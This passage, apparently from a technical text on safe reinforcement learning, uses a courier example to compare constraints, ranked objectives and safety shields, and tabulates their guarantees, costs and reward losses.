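The courier would earn an average reward of 10 on the open route if failures were ignored. A constraint of 0.95 lowers this to 6.67 and prevents five failures per hundred runs, a loss of 0.67 in average reward for each failure prevented. A strict ranking loses reward at the same rate but prevents nine failures, which lowers the reward to 4. A shield that checks each route separately against a limit of 0.95 leads the courier to the middle route, where the loss is 0.83 for each failure prevented.

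In practice, agents also lose reward because some methods are harder to learn with, as the comparison of RECREG with ProbShield showed. So a method's place in the table below doesn't predict how much reward an agent will earn on a particular task.

The last column shows how much reward the courier gives up compared with the open route. The constraint and the risk-limited shield both use a limit of 0.95.

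| Method | Prior knowledge | Guarantee during training | Guarantee at convergence | Sample cost | Computation | Courier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded reward | A margin for each proposition | None | High average robustness, but not high satisfaction | Often low, because near misses earn partial credit | Standard learning with a monitor or recent history | 0 |
| Probability to maximise | None for convergence in the limit; a recurrence time or p_min for a PAC guarantee without a deadline | None in general; regret bounds limit total losses | Highest satisfaction probability, with suitable settings | Polynomial with a deadline; otherwise depends on the rarest important event | Learning on the product MDP | 6 |
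| Constraint | An attainable threshold; an estimate of the slack for strict feasibility | None if a multiplier enforces it | Threshold met exactly or within a tolerance | Similar to ordinary learning if relaxed; grows with 1/slack² if strict | A series of ordinary MDPs, one for each multiplier value | 3.33 |
| Higher-ranked objective | Tolerances that suit the real differences between actions | None | Highest satisfaction probability, within the slack | High if policies nearly tie | A value estimate or training stage for each objective | 6 if strict; 4 with a slack of 0.03 |
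| Worst-case shield | Every possible outcome | No violations of a safety formula | The same, while the shield stays on | None for safety | A game solved in advance, which can become very large | No shield exists |
| Risk-limited shield | Transition probabilities, or samples of every action | Failure probability within the limit, if the shield tracks total risk correctly | The same, while the shield stays on | None if the probabilities are known; otherwise high for small risks | Risk calculations, and sometimes a larger action space | 5 for single routes; 3.33 for random draws |
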